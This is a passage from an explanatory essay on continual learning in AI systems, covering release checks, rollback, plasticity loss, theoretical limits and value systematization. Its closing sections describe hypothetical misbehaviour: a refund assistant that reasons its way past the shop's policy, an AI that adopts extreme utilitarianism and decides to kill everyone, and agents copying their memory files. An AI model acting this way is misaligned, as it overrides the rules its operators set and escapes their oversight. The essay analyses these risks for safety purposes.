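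The existing results are only somewhat encouraging. In Shao and colleagues' self-trained model, more safety training raised the share of safe replies by only about three percentage points. OpenAI's goblins spread from a reward for a personality, so each new round of character training also needs testing for side effects. The written standard may also be inconsistent. If it requires the refund assistant always to please the customer and always to follow the policy, more training on it won't settle how to handle a late request.

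Release checks stop a bad update from reaching users. *ESCROW* (2026) proposes one for agents with a fixed model and a changing library of skills. One process revises the skills, and another decides whether the evidence justifies deploying them. The check runs each case several times and keeps the results for different kinds of business separate, so that an improvement on routine cases can't hide a decline on serious ones. Such a check can also block an update that introduces a contradiction, if the test includes linked items.

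A badly designed check will preserve old contradictions. If the developer counts any departure from the reference version's answers as a regression, an update that corrects the casual refunds will fail the test. The answer key should come from the shop's policy wherever there is one. Splitting the results into more categories also raises the risk of rejecting a good update by chance, so the developer has to allow for false alarms.

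If a fault gets through, the developer can roll back to an earlier version. Rolling back eight days at one update every five hours discards about 38 updates, including the useful ones. The developer must also restore the memories from the same time. Otherwise, the older weights will run with newer memories, which may create a new internal mismatch. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of continual learning in industry, describes how updates to a general model spread to the specialised models and applications built on it. A rollback therefore has to reach those models and applications too.

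The most thorough remedy is to retrain from a clean base on old and new data together. This removes the effects of the order in which the model learned things, along with changes that no current data supports, but it is expensive. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes a technology company whose 92-billion-weight coding model serves more than 100,000 of its developers. The company runs full post-training on a schedule because of its cost, and between runs its teams test new data by fine-tuning an existing checkpoint.

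Memory takes far fewer resources to rebuild, and comparing the rebuilt version with the current one can reveal hidden faults. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) cites a coding system whose searchable views of a codebase could differ from a full rebuild even though every incremental update had finished without an error. But a rebuild reproduces any conflict in the source data, such as the opposing feedback from the shop's staff and customers.

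### Losing the ability to learn

A system can also become too stable. A network that loses plasticity gradually gets worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers old ones, so it may keep a contradiction because it can no longer learn the correction. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) cites experiments by Dohare and colleagues (2024) in which networks lost plasticity after long training on changing data, and smaller networks lost it sooner.

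To test whether language models have the same problem, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell and discarded it.

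All the models eventually learned Vietnamese less efficiently. The decline began right after the first cycle for the two smallest models, but only after the seventh for the model with 83 million weights. The largest model at first improved by more than 1.5%, presumably because the other languages helped. Larger models declined later, but the delay grew more slowly than model size, so a model twice as large could take less than twice as much training before declining. These models are tiny by commercial standards, and the study can't show when a commercial product would start to decline.

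Networks may lose less of their ability to learn on real data than in experiments. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks stay adaptable much longer when their tasks change gradually, and argues that tests with abrupt changes may exaggerate the problem. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found some loss even when they mixed the languages throughout training, so gradual change may delay the problem without preventing it. A developer can check for this loss by regularly teaching a copy of the system something new and recording how much training it needs.

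### The theoretical limits

Some of these difficulties would remain even with better engineering. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) define a learner as optimal if, after every task, its weights still meet a chosen standard on all the tasks so far. Each task allows a certain set of weight settings, and the learner must find a setting that lies in every set.

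In the two-weight example, any weights on the line w₁ = 1 satisfy the first lesson, and any on the line 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = −1 satisfy the second. Only the point where the lines cross, (1, −2), satisfies both. A learner that keeps only its current weights after the first lesson, (1, 0), has no record of the rest of the first line, so it can't determine where to move when the second lesson arrives. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal learner needs what they call perfect memory, which means enough information about past tasks to find the remaining solutions whatever comes next. This helps explain why replay tends to do better than penalties on weights, which retain only a rough summary of the past.

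Finding the common point is easy with straight lines but NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. This result concerns the worst case for a learner that assumes nothing about its future tasks, so it doesn't rule out good performance on a refund desk, where most requests resemble earlier ones. The result also assumes a common solution exists. If staff and customers demand opposite answers to the same request, no amount of memory or computing will satisfy both.

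Checking consistency is similarly hard in the worst case. Fifty independent yes-or-no facts have 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion, possible combinations, and nobody knows a fast method that always determines whether a set of rules allows any of them. Programs often solve much larger practical problems by exploiting their structure. But an AI system's beliefs don't come as a list of rules, so someone must first decide which statements to check.

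In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) studied how well a reasoner with limited computing power could assign probabilities to mathematical statements before it could prove them. Their algorithm treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. It sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

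In the limit, the prices obey the probability axioms and updating incoherence disappears. But the theorem gives no useful bound on how long this takes, and the prices may be inconsistent on any particular day. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and it learns from a growing list of proven statements, which is a much better source than customer ratings. Logical induction shows that a reasoner can approach coherence without checking everything, but it offers little help to a shop that needs consistent answers soon.

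Even when a system can be kept coherent, doing so may not be worthwhile. Hase and colleagues list "coherence at all cost" among the open problems of model editing, because computation used to keep beliefs consistent is not available for the system's other goals. Suppose a nightly check costs the shop £40 and prevents three mistaken refunds worth £12 each. The shop loses £4 a night on the check, but it may still want to run it if the mistakes favour one group of customers. A hospital would care far more about preventing contradictory advice about doses.

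### Will capable systems become coherent?

Even very capable systems may stay incoherent. Their memory and computing power are limited, and Hägele and colleagues found that a model's errors vary more when it reasons for longer. A system that learns more also has more dispositions that could conflict, and ordinary training corrects only the conflicts that affect the training score. However, Mazeika and colleagues found fewer circular preferences in larger models. Those models were not learning between questions, so the result does not show that coherence would survive a long series of updates.

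Another view is that training and reflection will make a system's values more unified. The researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematization. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes his description of an agent coming to treat its earlier values as "examples or special cases of other simpler and more broadly-scoped values". Ngo's main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, replacing many separate rules with the goal of maximising welfare.

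The paper predicts that conflict between goals will be one trigger for reflection. An agent that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where it can't be all three, and may settle them by ranking one goal above the others. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, for instance, Anthropic says it hopes the model will endorse the document's values after careful thought. A system that keeps learning can save the conclusions it reaches this way and pass them to any copies that share its memory.

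Greater unity can make a system worse. The refund assistant might notice that its policy often conflicts with pleasing customers and conclude that the policy exists only to keep customers happy. If it saved that conclusion and granted every refund request, its contradictions would disappear, but the shop's return period would have no effect. The paper gives more serious examples, such as an AI that adopts an extreme form of utilitarianism and decides to end suffering by killing everyone. According to the paper, though, some systematization is likely to be desirable, since it can extend moral concern to animals or reconcile values that seemed incompatible.

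One objection to this prediction is that an agent could think hard about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. The paper replies that planning involves asking whether subgoals are worthwhile, so a capable agent will have the habit of questioning goals. It concedes that this habit may not extend to the agent's highest goals. The argument is plausible, but no experiment has yet shown a deployed system unifying its values this way through continual learning.

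A more modest view is that developers don't need coherence everywhere if they keep updates bounded and readable. Bounded updates limit how far a system can move from the version evaluators tested, and readable ones let people inspect what it has learned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that such updates may be enough for most learning on the job. Developers could keep less restricted systems mostly internal and release snapshots as often as they can evaluate them.

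The paper also gives reasons why this arrangement might not last. It quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that inventing whole new fields would require changing the weights, and doubts that language models could invent such fields at all. If systems with unrestricted learning proved much more capable, competition could push companies to release them, and open-source developers might do so anyway. Readable memories are also risky because an agent can copy a text file much more easily than it can steal a model's weights.

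For the refund assistant, the modest view is the most convincing, because the shop has a written policy, staff can read every note that affects it, and an evaluator can test the linked requests whenever a note changes. The guarantee would still be narrow. Reason and colleagues stress that a system that passes their test of updating for one history, target and kind of update may fail when any of these changes, so the shop would need a new test if it moved from saving notes to training the weights.
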